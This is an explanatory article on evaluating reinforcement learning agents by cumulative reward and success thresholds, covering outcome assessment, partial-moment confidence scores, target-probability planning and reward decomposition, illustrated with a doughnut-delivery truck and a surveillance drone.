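# Judging reinforcement learning agents by cumulative reward and a success threshold

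## What does it mean to judge an agent by its return and a threshold?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a series of decisions by giving it numerical rewards. The program is the agent, everything it acts on is its environment, and the total reward it collects in one attempt at a task is its return, or score. People who build agents often use the score to measure ability too, by choosing a threshold and calling the agent competent if its score reaches it. This takes little extra work because training already produces the score, but it is less clear that users can learn what they need to know from it.

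In the running example of *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a self-driving truck delivers doughnuts on a road network where a motorcycle gang will steal them if it meets the truck. A dispatch supervisor at the bakery has to decide whether to send the truck out, but can't steer it and doesn't know how its software works. Being told only that the truck's expected score is 200 would be almost useless to the supervisor, who would also need to know what earns points, how far single runs stray from 200, and what a bad run looks like.

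### From a run to a score

At every moment the task is in some state, which in the truck example consists of the positions of the truck and the gang. The truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put, and the agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses one of these actions in each state. The state changes after each action, partly by chance, since the gang moves too, and the reward function gives the agent a number for that step. Israelsen and colleagues use −100 for every step on which the truck is still on the road and free, −1000 if the gang catches it, and +1000 when it reaches its destination. An episode is one complete attempt, from the starting state to an end state or a time limit, and a trajectory is the full record of states and actions in an episode.

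The return adds up the rewards of one episode:

$$G = r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + r(s_T, a_T)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function and $T$ is the last step. A truck that spends six steps on the road and then arrives has a return of 6 × (−100) + 1000 = 400. If the gang catches it after three steps, the return is 3 × (−100) − 1000 = −1300.

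The same policy from the same starting point can produce either result, depending on where the gang goes. The return is therefore a random quantity, and training usually aims to maximize its average. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, where the expectation is taken over all trajectories the policy might produce. The supervisor's 200 is such an average. The same vocabulary applies beyond vehicles, and Murphy devotes a chapter to language models, whose rewards may come from human feedback or from an automatic check of the answer.

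Many algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and favours early rewards over late ones.

This makes scores easy to misread. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a textbook section, points out that plots of cumulative reward show the undiscounted total, while the algorithms optimize the discounted one. The two can differ greatly. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the return for the six-step delivery falls from 400 to about 63. A truck that has to score at least 0 has ten steps to arrive without discounting, but only six with it. Israelsen and colleagues compute the truck's policy with a discount factor and then judge it on the undiscounted sum, as is usual when assessing an agent.

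"Cumulative reward" can also mean a running total across training, which is easy to confuse with the return. The textbook section plots this total over 200,000 steps, including the period when the agent is still learning and making mistakes. The curve therefore reflects both the reward lost during learning and how good the policy became. That matters for an agent that has to learn on the job, but the supervisor's truck has finished training, so the supervisor cares about the policy it will drive with.

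### What "good at the task" can mean

Judging an agent by its return most commonly means looking for a high average return. Two imaginary trucks show how this works under the rewards above. The cautious one always arrives in eight steps, so it returns 200 every time. The fast one arrives in two steps on nine runs out of ten, for a return of 800. On the tenth run, the gang catches it after two steps, for a return of −1200. The fast truck's average is 600, which puts it well ahead on this measure.

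But the supervisor is about to send out one truck, once, and might want to know how likely that episode is to reach an acceptable return. The lowest acceptable return is the success threshold, $R^*$. Israelsen and colleagues set it at 0 for the delivery problem. Because of how the rewards add up, meeting this threshold means that the truck reaches its destination within ten steps and the gang never catches it. The cautious truck does this every time and the fast truck nine times in ten, so the cautious truck now ranks higher, although both trucks drive exactly as before.

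Averages describe runs least well when the runs go either very well or very badly. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a typical delivery 10,000 times with an optimal policy, and the returns fell into two clusters, one for safe arrivals and a slightly larger one for captures. The average of two clusters can be a score that hardly any run gets. The textbook section reports the same pattern in a small game, where the total depends on whether the agent ever learns to visit a repair station.

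Thresholds on the return are common. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation for a standard test task in which an agent lands a small spacecraft, counts an episode as a solution if it scores at least 200 points. The lander gains points for getting closer to the pad and slowing down, and loses points for tilting. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3, and the episode ends with a bonus of 100 for a safe landing or a penalty of 100 for a crash. A reader needs to know these weights to work out roughly what a 200-point landing involves.

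An agent can also be trained for the threshold directly. *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (2023) replaces the average with the probability that the return exceeds a chosen value. It is aimed at safety applications, where the risk of a bad result matters most. *R2L* (2025) has the same aim and adds to the state how much return the agent still has to collect. The agent needs this information because the best action depends on its return so far. After nine steps on the road, the truck can only finish at 0 or better by arriving on the very next step, so it has nothing to lose by cutting through the gang's street. A truck at the same corner after two steps has time to wait.

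Counting only passes and failures ignores how far each return is from the threshold. With the threshold $R^*$ at 0, arriving one step late (−100) and losing the whole load after ten steps (−2000) count as the same failure. One way to address this is outcome assessment, a confidence score that also weighs how far returns land above or below $R^*$.

A standard can also leave reward out and name the results that a user wants. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) gives two examples: packages delivered, where more is better, and craters hit, where fewer is better. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, simulate a small surveillance drone whose supervisor might ask whether it will finish with at least 40% of its battery, reach its first site within 20 seconds, or visit four or more of its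 six sites. The supervisor could check the answers against the flight log. But the answers may conflict, and somebody has to decide which matters most. With a return, that decision is made in advance, whether or not it is a good one.

### Competence and who sets the standard

Whichever meaning one picks, somebody has to decide what counts as good enough. Israelsen and colleagues define an agent's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of it if it is to carry out tasks up to a desired standard. Skills are general capabilities, while behaviours are the agent's performance and approach on a particular task. The competency standard is the benchmark, or set of benchmarks, with which the evaluator compares the agent's results. Assessing competence means working out how far the agent can achieve the outcomes or behaviours specified in the standard, on a given task or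 set of tasks.

Under this definition, nobody can judge an agent's competence from its software alone, because competence also depends on the task and the surroundings. Israelsen and colleagues remark that a truck fit to deliver doughnuts is just as fit to deliver bread or medical supplies, because the cargo doesn't change the difficulty of the drive. But the truck may not be fit to follow a late instruction to save fuel or avoid potholes if its designers never planned for it.

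The standard can come from an individual user, a company's policy, a design specification, or a professional or legal body. The evaluator who applies it might be the dispatcher, the owner of the bakery, a systems engineer, a city official, or another piece of software. The agent can also assess itself, which is the case that most interests Israelsen and colleagues. These parties can judge the same delivery truck by different standards, such as the expected time to finish, the rate of successful deliveries, the share of doughnuts damaged on the way, the number of police tickets and complaints, or a minimum expected reward.

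A threshold on the return is a legitimate competency standard, but it is harder to interpret than the others in that list. A city official can count complaints and a baker can count squashed doughnuts, but both would need help from whoever wrote the reward function to understand a minimum reward. This matters most before a run, when the supervisor has to decide from a forecast because there are no results yet.

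### Three objections to the return

Conlon and colleagues raise three objections to judging an agent by its return. Their objections address outcome assessment, but also apply to any verdict based on a return and $R^*$.

The return carries no information about particular or intermediate outcomes, because a sum doesn't preserve its parts. From a return of 200, the supervisor can work out that the truck arrived after eight steps, but not whether it kept four junctions away from the gang or slipped past it at the last corner, or what state the doughnuts were in. How often users care about the missing detail is an open question.

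Another objection is that the terms of a reward function need not be proportional to what users value. In the truck's reward, the penalty for capture equals the penalty for ten steps of delay. Israelsen and colleagues chose these figures arbitrarily, as an illustration, and a baker who stands to lose a full load might equate capture with a hundred steps. Conlon and colleagues note that designers of real agents often tune rewards heavily until the agent behaves well. The final weights then reflect what worked in training, which may differ from what anyone values. Unlike the loss of detail, this fault is avoidable in principle, because a designer could find out what users value and write the reward accordingly. Israelsen and colleagues offer total reward as a measure of outcomes on the condition that the reward function meaningfully reflects user preferences.

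Conlon and colleagues also object that a threshold in reward units assumes the user knows the reward function. A threshold of zero means "within ten steps, and free" only to someone who knows about the +1000 and the −100. The scale is also arbitrary. Doubling every reward would not change the truck's routes, but a threshold of 200 would then allow nine steps instead of eight. The 200 points in *Lunar Lander* are partly the result of such a choice. According to the task's version history, an early revision renormalized the reward to 200.

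How serious this objection is depends on who has to choose the threshold. Conlon and colleagues have in mind people who operate small drones, and they mention that soldiers need only ten days of training to fly the Raven, a common model. Such operators may know their mission very well but have no background in reinforcement learning. The objection has little force for an engineer who wrote the reward function, because that engineer is much better equipped to choose a threshold.

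Conlon and colleagues raise these objections briefly, to motivate generalized outcome assessment, a score that applies the threshold to ranked outcomes instead of to the return. Their experiments test the new score in calm and windy conditions but do not include the old one for comparison. The objections are plausible, but they still need to be tested against the way people compute confidence from returns and against the reward functions that designers actually write.

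## How is a confidence score computed from returns and a threshold?

Outcome assessment (OA) scores an agent's possible returns from −1 to 1, based on how often and how far they fall above or below a success threshold. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, credit Matthew Aitken and colleagues with proposing it in 2016. OA is one part of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework in which an agent assesses its own fitness for a task before starting. The other parts assess whether the agent understood its user, whether its model matches the world, how good its planning method is, and how it has performed in the past.

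Aitken's calculation assumes that all of those other parts are perfect. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) lists the assumptions: the model is accurate, the reward function matches what the user wants, the policy is optimal, and the agent has met the task before. The only uncertainty left is the randomness in the task itself.

### From simulated runs to a score

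To compute the score, a computer first runs the agent's policy through a model of the task many times from the same starting conditions. Each simulated episode, or rollout, produces one return. The doughnut truck has a hand-built model that includes the probabilities of the gang's moves. The surveillance drone of Conlon and colleagues has no such table of probabilities, and it has no fixed policy because it plans again at every step. They suggest simulating whole flights, including the planning, and using those as the rollouts.

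Together the returns form a distribution, which shows how often each return occurs. Once the user has chosen a threshold $R^*$, the computer takes two averages over all the runs:

$$\text{UPM} = E[\max(G - R^*,\, 0)] \qquad \text{LPM} = E[\max(R^* - G,\, 0)]$$

Here $G$ is the return of a run and $E$ means the average. UPM, the upper partial moment, is the average amount by which returns exceed the threshold, with every run that falls short counting as zero. LPM, the lower partial moment, is the average shortfall, with every run that passes counting as zero. Since both averages cover all the runs, a shortfall of 1000 on one run in ten adds 100 to the LPM. The score is then

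$$\text{OA} = \frac{\text{UPM} - \text{LPM}}{\text{UPM} + \text{LPM}}$$

OA is 1 if some runs score above the threshold and none score below it, −1 if some score below it and none score above it, and 0 if the two moments are equal. A run whose return equals the threshold passes but adds nothing to either moment.

Aitken derived this formula from the ratio UPM/LPM. That ratio can grow without limit, so he passed it through a logistic curve that maps it to the range from −1 to 1. The steepness of the curve is a free choice. In the version of Israelsen and colleagues, a steeper curve would turn a ratio of 5 into 0.92 instead of 0.67. The ranking of agents would stay the same, but because scores depend on the steepness chosen, their size has no natural unit. The last step replaces the number with a verbal label for the user.

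A little algebra makes the formula easier to understand. The gains minus the shortfalls are just the mean return minus the threshold, so

$$\text{OA} = \frac{E[G] - R^*}{E\,|G - R^*|}$$

The score, OA, is the average margin divided by the average distance from the threshold $R^*$. It is therefore positive when the mean return is above $R^*$ and negative when it is below. The rest of the distribution affects only how far the score lies from zero.

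### An even chance with a score of two thirds

Israelsen and colleagues give an example in which the return is either −5 or 25, with equal probability, and the threshold is 0. The upper partial moment is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the lower one is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. OA is therefore 10/15, or 2/3, even though the agent beats the threshold only half the time. The score is high because 25 is five times as far from the threshold as −5.

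Moving the threshold changes the score. With $R^*$ at 10, both moments are 7.5 and OA is 0. With $R^*$ at 20, OA is −2/3, but the chance of passing is one half in every case.

The return in this example has an even chance of exceeding the threshold, so the score of 2/3 is not the probability of exceeding it. Israelsen and colleagues nonetheless describe this result as "fairly likely" to exceed the threshold. They also describe a score of 1 as certainty of vastly exceeding the threshold, but in their own examples a set of returns scores 1 whenever all of them are above the threshold, even by a small margin.

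A user who cares only about passing can replace the two moments with the probabilities of a return above and below the threshold. In the coin-toss case, their ratio is 1, and the same squeezing gives a score of 0. In general, a probability $p$ of passing becomes a score of $2p - 1$, so the score contains the same information as $p$ on a less familiar scale. Israelsen and colleagues recommend this version for tasks that end in simple success or failure, and wherever the margin doesn't matter. They find it too coarse otherwise.

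They call this ratio of probabilities the Omega ratio, which can confuse readers who know the term from finance. *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020) gives Keating and Shadwick's original definition, which subtracts the threshold from the mean, divides the result by the average shortfall, and adds one. This equals UPM/LPM, so the coin-toss agent has an Omega ratio of 5 in finance and 1 in the work on self-confidence.

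The finance literature also indicates when partial moments are useful. Investments are usually judged by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average gain over a baseline by the standard deviation. *Risk management under Omega measure* (2015) proves that the Sharpe ratio and Omega pick the same best portfolio if returns follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the bell curve. They can disagree when returns are lopsided. An agent whose returns cluster evenly around their mean may therefore gain little from OA. The choice of measure matters for returns like the truck's, which fall into two unequal clusters.

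### Why the score is separate from the agent's value function

An agent that plans its actions often already has a value function, which estimates the expected discounted return from each state. Israelsen and colleagues reject judging the agent by whether this value stays above some minimum. The evaluator would have to set a minimum for every state, including states the agent rarely visits. The value function also gives only the average return, leaving out the spread, the worst case and the size of rare disasters. And because designers tune the rewards so heavily, the resulting values may mean little to anyone else.

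They therefore define a second measure, a "meta-utility", which compares the agent's results with those the evaluator wants. It applies only once a policy exists. The agent chooses its actions with the value function and uses the meta-utility only to report on itself, so the evaluator can change the standard without retraining anything.

One of the two requirements Israelsen and colleagues place on such a measure is that it should ideally agree with the value function, so that a policy with a higher value gets a higher score, and vice versa. This is in tension with their reasons for wanting a separate measure. If the two always agreed, they would rank every pair of policies identically, and the information about spread and disasters could never change a ranking.

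OA with partial moments doesn't meet the requirement, as the cautious and fast trucks show. At a threshold of 0, the cautious truck never falls short, so its OA is 1. The fast truck has nine returns of 800 for every −1200, so its moments are 720 and 120 and its OA is about 0.71, even though its mean is higher. A supervisor with one load of doughnuts may well prefer the OA ranking. But accepting that ranking means dropping the requirement that OA agree with the mean, or at least weakening it to something like "a better policy should usually score higher".

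The other requirement is that the measure should suit the way people judge risk. Israelsen and colleagues draw on cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people weigh uncertain results. It holds that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give too much weight to extreme events. Using the theory directly would mean estimating each user's attitudes, which is difficult, so Israelsen and colleagues choose partial moments as a simpler, related measure. In OA, the threshold serves as the reference point, but losses get no extra weight, since a point below $R^*$ counts exactly as much as a point above it. More general versions of the ratio can restore that weight, but they have more settings to choose.

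### The delivery truck on easy and hard roads

The truck receives −100 per step, −1000 for capture and +1000 for arrival, so a threshold of 0 is equivalent to a deadline of ten steps, and a threshold of 500 to a deadline of five. This equivalence holds only for thresholds above −1000, because a capture always leaves the return at −1000 or below. With a threshold of −1300, a truck that takes 23 steps to arrive counts as a success, but so does one that the gang captures after three.

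The deadline comes from the step penalty. In their 2018 paper, Israelsen and colleagues used the same road problem, presented as a convoy escorting a VIP past a pursuer, with a penalty of only 1 per step. A threshold of 0 would have allowed that convoy 1,000 steps.

Israelsen and colleagues used value iteration to compute the policy for the histogram of 10,000 simulated delivery attempts. This algorithm finds the best action in every state by repeatedly updating its estimates of the states' values. Captures slightly outnumbered deliveries, so OA at a threshold of 0 was negative. They attribute the low score to the roads and the starting positions, because the policy was already optimal.

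The score can be negative even when an agent succeeds more often than it fails. Suppose a truck arrives in six steps on three runs out of four, for a return of 400, and loses its load after three steps on the fourth, for −1300. The upper partial moment is 300 and the lower one is 325, so OA is −0.04. The probability-based score for the same truck is 0.5. On this task an arrival earns less than 1000 and a capture loses at least 1000, so OA can reach zero only if the truck delivers on more than half its runs. Whether that is a reasonable point for neutral confidence depends on whether the capture penalty reflects what a lost load costs the bakery.

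Israelsen and colleagues also tried three road maps, with 1,000 runs on each and the same rewards, threshold and optimal planning. On the hardest map, the truck can't reach its destination without meeting the gang, and OA is −1. OA is still negative on the next map, where the truck has some chance of escape, but few roads lead to the destination and success depends on the gang making the wrong moves. The easiest map has several escape routes and several ways to the destination, and OA is positive.

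The driver is optimal on all three maps, so the scores measure how hard the task is. The 2018 paper compares this with an athlete, whose ability is separate from their position in the current match. A strong player can be too far behind to win. The reverse case is more dangerous because a weak player may also misjudge the match. A poor planner's OA deserves less trust for the same reason.

The maps also show a limitation that Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. The truck loses points for every step it spends dodging the gang, so the optimal policy takes risks to arrive sooner. OA therefore reflects the truck's ability to arrive quickly and indicates little about its ability to evade the gang. Without the step penalty, all arrivals would return 1000, so no threshold could express a deadline. A truck still circling the back streets when the time limit ran out would return 0, and with $R^*$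 at 0 it would pass.

### Different prospects with the same score

OA is a single number, so different distributions can produce the same value. An agent that gains or loses 5 with equal probability scores 0 at a threshold of 0, and so does one that gains or loses 25. Israelsen and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which a likely small gain with a rare large loss scores the same as a likely small loss with a rare large gain.

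Agents with very different results can have the same OA. Suppose a steady agent finishes 100 above the threshold in nine runs out of ten and 300 below it in the tenth, while a gambling agent finishes 100 below it in nine runs out of ten and 2700 above it in the tenth. Both have an OA of 0.5.

| | Steady agent | Gambling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 90% | 10% |
| Score from probabilities | 0.8 | −0.8 |
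| OA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score from squared margins | 0 | 0.98 |

The last row shows one remedy that Israelsen and colleagues suggest, squaring each margin before averaging. This gives large margins more weight and separates the two agents. But it puts the gambler far ahead because its rare win is so large, while the probabilities put the steady agent far ahead. A user has to know which kind of difference matters before choosing between them. Squaring also doesn't distinguish the agent that gains or loses 5 from the one that gains or loses 25, since both still score 0.

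Separate thresholds for gains and losses would tell those two agents apart. If any return above 0 counts as a gain, but only returns below −10 count as losses, the agent that risks 5 scores 1 and the agent that risks 25 scores 0.25. The user must then choose two thresholds instead of one.

OA can also be computed at many thresholds and plotted as a curve, called a "confidence profile". Raising the threshold by 200 lowers the steady agent's score to −1, because it can never do that well, but lowers the gambler's only to −0.04. Lowering the threshold by 100 raises the gambler's score to 1 and the steady agent's to 0.8. A complete profile determines the whole distribution of returns, but a user has to read a curve instead of a single score. Israelsen and colleagues also suggest computing separate scores for separate results, or ranking the results and scoring those instead of the return.

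In *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, McGinley and Ahmed (2020) present a prototype screen for the supervisor of a lunar rover that has to reach rock samples without getting stuck or running out of fuel. The screen shows the estimated distribution of returns itself, with several values of $R^*$ marked on it, and links points along the curve to routes on a map. This link may be the most useful part, because it shows what a given return would look like on the ground. McGinley and Ahmed describe the screen as part of a planned user study and report no results from it.

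### Choosing a policy to reach the target

OA evaluates an existing policy. Israelsen and colleagues note that the ratio of partial moments is easy to compute for such a policy but awkward to use as a planning goal. The probability of passing the threshold is a more natural goal, and operations researchers studied it long before the recent work on training agents to pass one.

Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, fix a target and look for the policy most likely to reach it. In their example, a traveller driving to the airport cares less about the average journey time than about catching the plane. The paper also cites studies in which people treat risk mainly as failing to reach a set goal.

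Xu and Mannor's smallest example shows how much more often an agent can succeed by tracking its return so far. The agent first gains or loses 1 point with equal probability. It then chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that gains 1 or loses 2 with equal probability. It succeeds if its total is at least 0. An agent that always chooses the same action, whether safe or risky, succeeds half the time. An agent that plays safe after a gain and takes the risk after a loss succeeds three-quarters of the time.

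Finding the best policy is hard in general. Xu and Mannor prove this by turning the knapsack problem into a decision task. The knapsack problem asks whether some selection of items reaches a given total value without exceeding a weight limit, and it has no known fast method that works for all cases. In the decision task, the agent considers the items one at a time. Taking an item of weight $w$ earns its value, but the agent survives with probability only $1/2^w$ and otherwise receives a huge penalty. The chance of surviving every choice is then 1/2 raised to the total weight of the items taken. A policy can therefore reach the target value with probability at least $1/2^W$ exactly when some selection of items reaches that value and weighs at most $W$. A fast method for all target problems would thus solve every knapsack problem quickly too.

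The problem is easier when rewards are small whole numbers. Xu and Mannor's method includes the return so far in the state and replaces the original rewards with a single reward at the end, which is 1 if the total meets the target and 0 otherwise. Ordinary planning to maximize the average of this new reward then finds the policy most likely to meet the target. The running time grows with the size of the rewards, so finely graded rewards over long episodes take a lot of computation, though rounding them gives an approximate answer.

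The truck problem takes little extra computation. Until the episode ends, the return so far is −100 times the number of steps, so the planner only has to track the step count. A map with 13 junctions, a size that Israelsen and colleagues used in 2018, has 169 combinations of positions for the truck and the gang. Adding a step count from 0 to 10 makes 1,859 states, which a computer can handle easily.

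If the dispatcher had no deadline, even the clock would be unnecessary. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that maximizing the probability of reaching a set of good states before any bad one reduces to maximizing an expected total reward. If the truck receives a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else, its average return is the probability of delivery. The difficulty arises when success depends on an accumulated sum.

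Xu and Mannor also consider a compromise between the two aims, which is to maximize the average return while keeping the probability of success from falling below a minimum. Choosing at random can help here. Suppose the bakery requires at least a 95% chance of meeting the threshold. The fast truck falls short at 90%, and the cautious truck qualifies but averages only 200. Tossing a coin to choose between them before each delivery gives exactly 95% and an average of 400.

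Users often have more than one threshold. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, study demands such as arriving within a set time in 95% of cases while keeping fuel use below a limit in half of them. If every quantity can only accumulate, as time and fuel do, their algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the demand. They prove that no algorithm can answer every such question if the quantities can both rise and fall. This is a reason to keep separate running totals for time and fuel rather than use scores that mix bonuses with penalties.

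Computing the exact odds can be hard even when the policy is fixed. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) analyses whether a process with random costs stays within a budget with at least a given probability. It shows that this problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, even for processes that never return to an earlier state, because a few large costs can combine into an enormous number of different totals. If the agent can still choose between actions and the process can return to earlier states, solving the problem takes exponential time in the worst case. OA avoids this difficulty by relying on simulation, which gives only an estimate.

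Haase and Kiefer also consider the reverse problem of finding the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability. This may suit a supervisor who finds it easier to say "I need to be right 85% of the time" than to name a return. The supervisor can estimate the answer from a set of simulated runs by sorting the returns and finding the value that 85% of them reach. In the 10,000 deliveries that Israelsen and colleagues simulated, the truck loses its load on more than half the runs, so that value would fall among the captures, and no deadline, however generous, would be met 85% of the time.

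## What does a single return hide about an episode?

OA, the probability of passing and percentiles are all calculated from a list of returns, so none of them can recover information about an episode that its return leaves out. Some of that information is lost when the rewards are added together, and keeping the rewards separate would preserve it. That wouldn't help with anything the reward function doesn't score, because it was never in the rewards.

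### What addition removes

A return is a sum of rewards, so it doesn't show how large each reward was or when it arrived. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small map. An agent can go down and collect four coins worth 1 point each, one per step, or go up and reach a treasure chest worth 4. Both paths return 4, but an agent that had to stop halfway would have 2 points on the coin path and none on the chest path.

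Discounting makes the total depend on when rewards arrive. With a discount factor of 0.95, the coins are worth 3.52 and the chest 3.26. But the total doesn't reveal the timing, since a single reward of 3.26 on the first step would give the same return as the chest. Towers and colleagues point out that the sequence of expected rewards determines the total but can't be recovered from it.

How much a return hides depends on the reward function. The doughnut truck's return shows how long a successful delivery took, but not which route the truck followed.

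### The surveillance drone's points

Conlon and colleagues publish the full reward function of their surveillance drone, which plans by choosing the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. At each of the 60 one-second steps in a mission, the drone receives

$$R_t = 10\cdot[\text{new target}] - 0.01\cdot[\text{altitude} \le 0] + 0.004\cdot[\text{battery} \ge 0]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The drone captures a target by passing within 25 metres of it, and is rewarded only once for each of the six targets.

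Suppose the drone visits three targets and then spends the last 20 steps on the ground. Its return is 30 − 0.20 + 0.24 = 30.04, compared with 30.24 if it had stayed in the air. Both flights pass a threshold of 30, because 20 steps on the ground subtract only a fiftieth of what one target adds. Conlon and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their weights if the episode continues after a crash. If the episode ended at the crash, the return would be about 30.15, which also passes.

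A threshold of 30.2 would separate these two flights, but it would also pass a drone that visited four targets and then crashed, with a return of 40.04. No threshold on this return can enforce "at least three targets and no crash", because it would have to pass the safe flight at 30.24 and fail the crashed one at the higher return of 40.04.

Conlon and colleagues describe the battery term as a reward for conserving battery life, but the printed condition requires only that the charge be at or above zero. The drone therefore earns the same 0.004 with 90% of its battery left as with 1%. If the simulator stops the charge at zero, the condition holds at every step, so the term adds 0.24 to every full mission and can't favor plans that save power. The formula may be a misprint, but if it is correct, a supervisor can't tell from the return whether the drone will finish with 40% of its battery.

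With the battery term constant, the return depends only on the number of targets (0 to 6) and the number of steps on the ground (0 to 60), so it can take at most 427 values. Far more flights are possible. There are 120 ways to choose and order three of the six targets and 34,220 ways to spread three visits over 60 steps, which makes about 4.1 million combinations. All of them return 30.24 if the drone stays in the air. The drone couldn't physically fly most of them, but for those it could, the return doesn't show which targets it photographed or when.

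Someone who knows the weights can read the number of targets from the tens digit of 30.04 and the number of steps on the ground from the decimals, because the weights differ so much in size. This stops working if the display rounds the return to 30 or shows an average over several flights. An average of 30.24 could mean that every flight safely visited three targets, or that half of them visited one and half visited five.

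### Keeping a return for each term

The obvious remedy is not to add the terms together. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), replace the single reward at each step with a list that has one entry for each type of reward. The agent still tries to maximize the overall total, but each type now has its own total as well. For a recorded or simulated flight, this takes only some bookkeeping:

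| Flight | Targets | Safety | Battery | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets, then 20 steps on the ground | 30 | −0.20 | 0.24 | 30.04 |
| Four targets, then 20 steps on the ground | 40 | −0.20 | 0.24 | 40.04 |
| Three targets, no crash, battery at 60% | 30 | 0 | 0.24 | 30.24 |
| Three targets, no crash, battery at 5% | 30 | 0 | 0.24 | 30.24 |

The supervisor can now require at least 30 from targets and exactly 0 from safety, which rejects both crashed flights and accepts the other two. No threshold on the return could do this. But the last two rows are identical, because the reward function doesn't measure how much charge is left. The separate totals also don't show whether the drone reached its first site within 20 seconds, or whether it missed a fourth target by one metre or by 200.

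Averaging each reward term across flights also hides which outcomes occur together. Suppose half of the simulated flights visit four targets, half visit two, and half of all flights crash. The averages don't show whether the drone crashes on the four-target flights or the two-target ones. To find out, the supervisor needs the total for each term on each flight.

Juozapaitis and colleagues wanted instead to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward. A Q-value is the expected discounted return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. The separate values add up to the ordinary Q-value, so a user can see how much of an action's value comes from, say, saving fuel.

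The separate values are useful only if they all describe what the agent will actually do. An earlier method called HRA, designed to speed up learning, updates each value as if the agent will always choose the best action for that type of reward alone. On a small map with gold, treasure and cliffs, this led an agent beside the treasure to walk into a wall. Its gold value included gold it would collect later, and its treasure value still included the treasure, but no single path matched both forecasts. Juozapaitis and colleagues' method first finds the action with the highest total value, then updates every separate value as if the agent will take that action. They prove that the values converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in their tests on the small map, the networks' values came close to the true ones.

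To compare two actions, a user subtracts one list of values from the other. For long lists, Juozapaitis and colleagues propose a shorter explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If an action is ahead by 5, 3 and 1 on three types of reward and behind by 6 in total on the others, the explanation includes only the advantages of 5 and 3, because their sum of 8 is more than 6.

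Their most revealing case is *Lunar Lander*, with the reward split into eight parts. They expected an agent close to the ground to act mainly to avoid crashing, but the terms for speed and distance from the pad accounted for almost all of its decisions. Designers add such terms to make learning easier, a practice called reward shaping, and here the terms had largely replaced the reward for landing safely as the basis for the agent's decisions. An engineer looking only at the total score could easily have missed this. The case study was by and for specialists, however. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested with users whether non-specialists can use such displays.

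*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) trains its separate values with HRA and reports that learning in a driving simulation was comparable to learning without decomposition. This suggests that decomposition didn't harm the agent's performance, but it doesn't establish that each separate value is accurate, which an explanation requires.

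Splitting the return by type of reward still doesn't show when the rewards arrive. Towers and colleagues split it by time instead, training the agent to predict each of its next rewards separately, plus a single number for all later rewards. When they retrained existing agents for three Atari games this way, the agents played about as well as before. For long episodes, the method can group several steps together to keep the list of predictions short.

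Splitting a recorded drone flight's return by time would show the order of events, with 10.004 at each step with a capture and −0.006 at each step on the ground. A forecast is less clear because its entries are averages. An expected 5 points at step 20 could mean an even chance of a capture. *TalkToAgent* (2025) splits the expected return by both type and time, and uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code so that it returns the parts separately. Even with both splits, the drone's supervisor would not learn how much charge remains.

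That may be one reason many researchers explain agents through predicted states rather than rewards. Among the studies in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that explain an agent by its expected outcomes, 16 describe future states and 10 describe future rewards.

### Agents scored only on the final result

Developers often score language-model agents, which use software tools to work through a task, with a single reward at the end of the episode. The reward is 1 if a final check passes and 0 if it fails. With only one reward, summing loses no information, so decomposing the return can't recover any. Anything missing from the return is something the reward function never measured.

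In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 such episodes. Most came from tasks in a computer terminal, with smaller sets from software repair and biological data analysis. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each episode, meaning a decision that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

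In 343 episodes, 14% of the total, the agent solved the task despite a mistake. By the study's figures, these were roughly three in ten solved episodes. Of the episodes with a first mistake, 69.5% ended in failure. The end of an episode was little help in finding out what had gone wrong, because about 84% of the failed terminal and software episodes finished on a step that looked correct.

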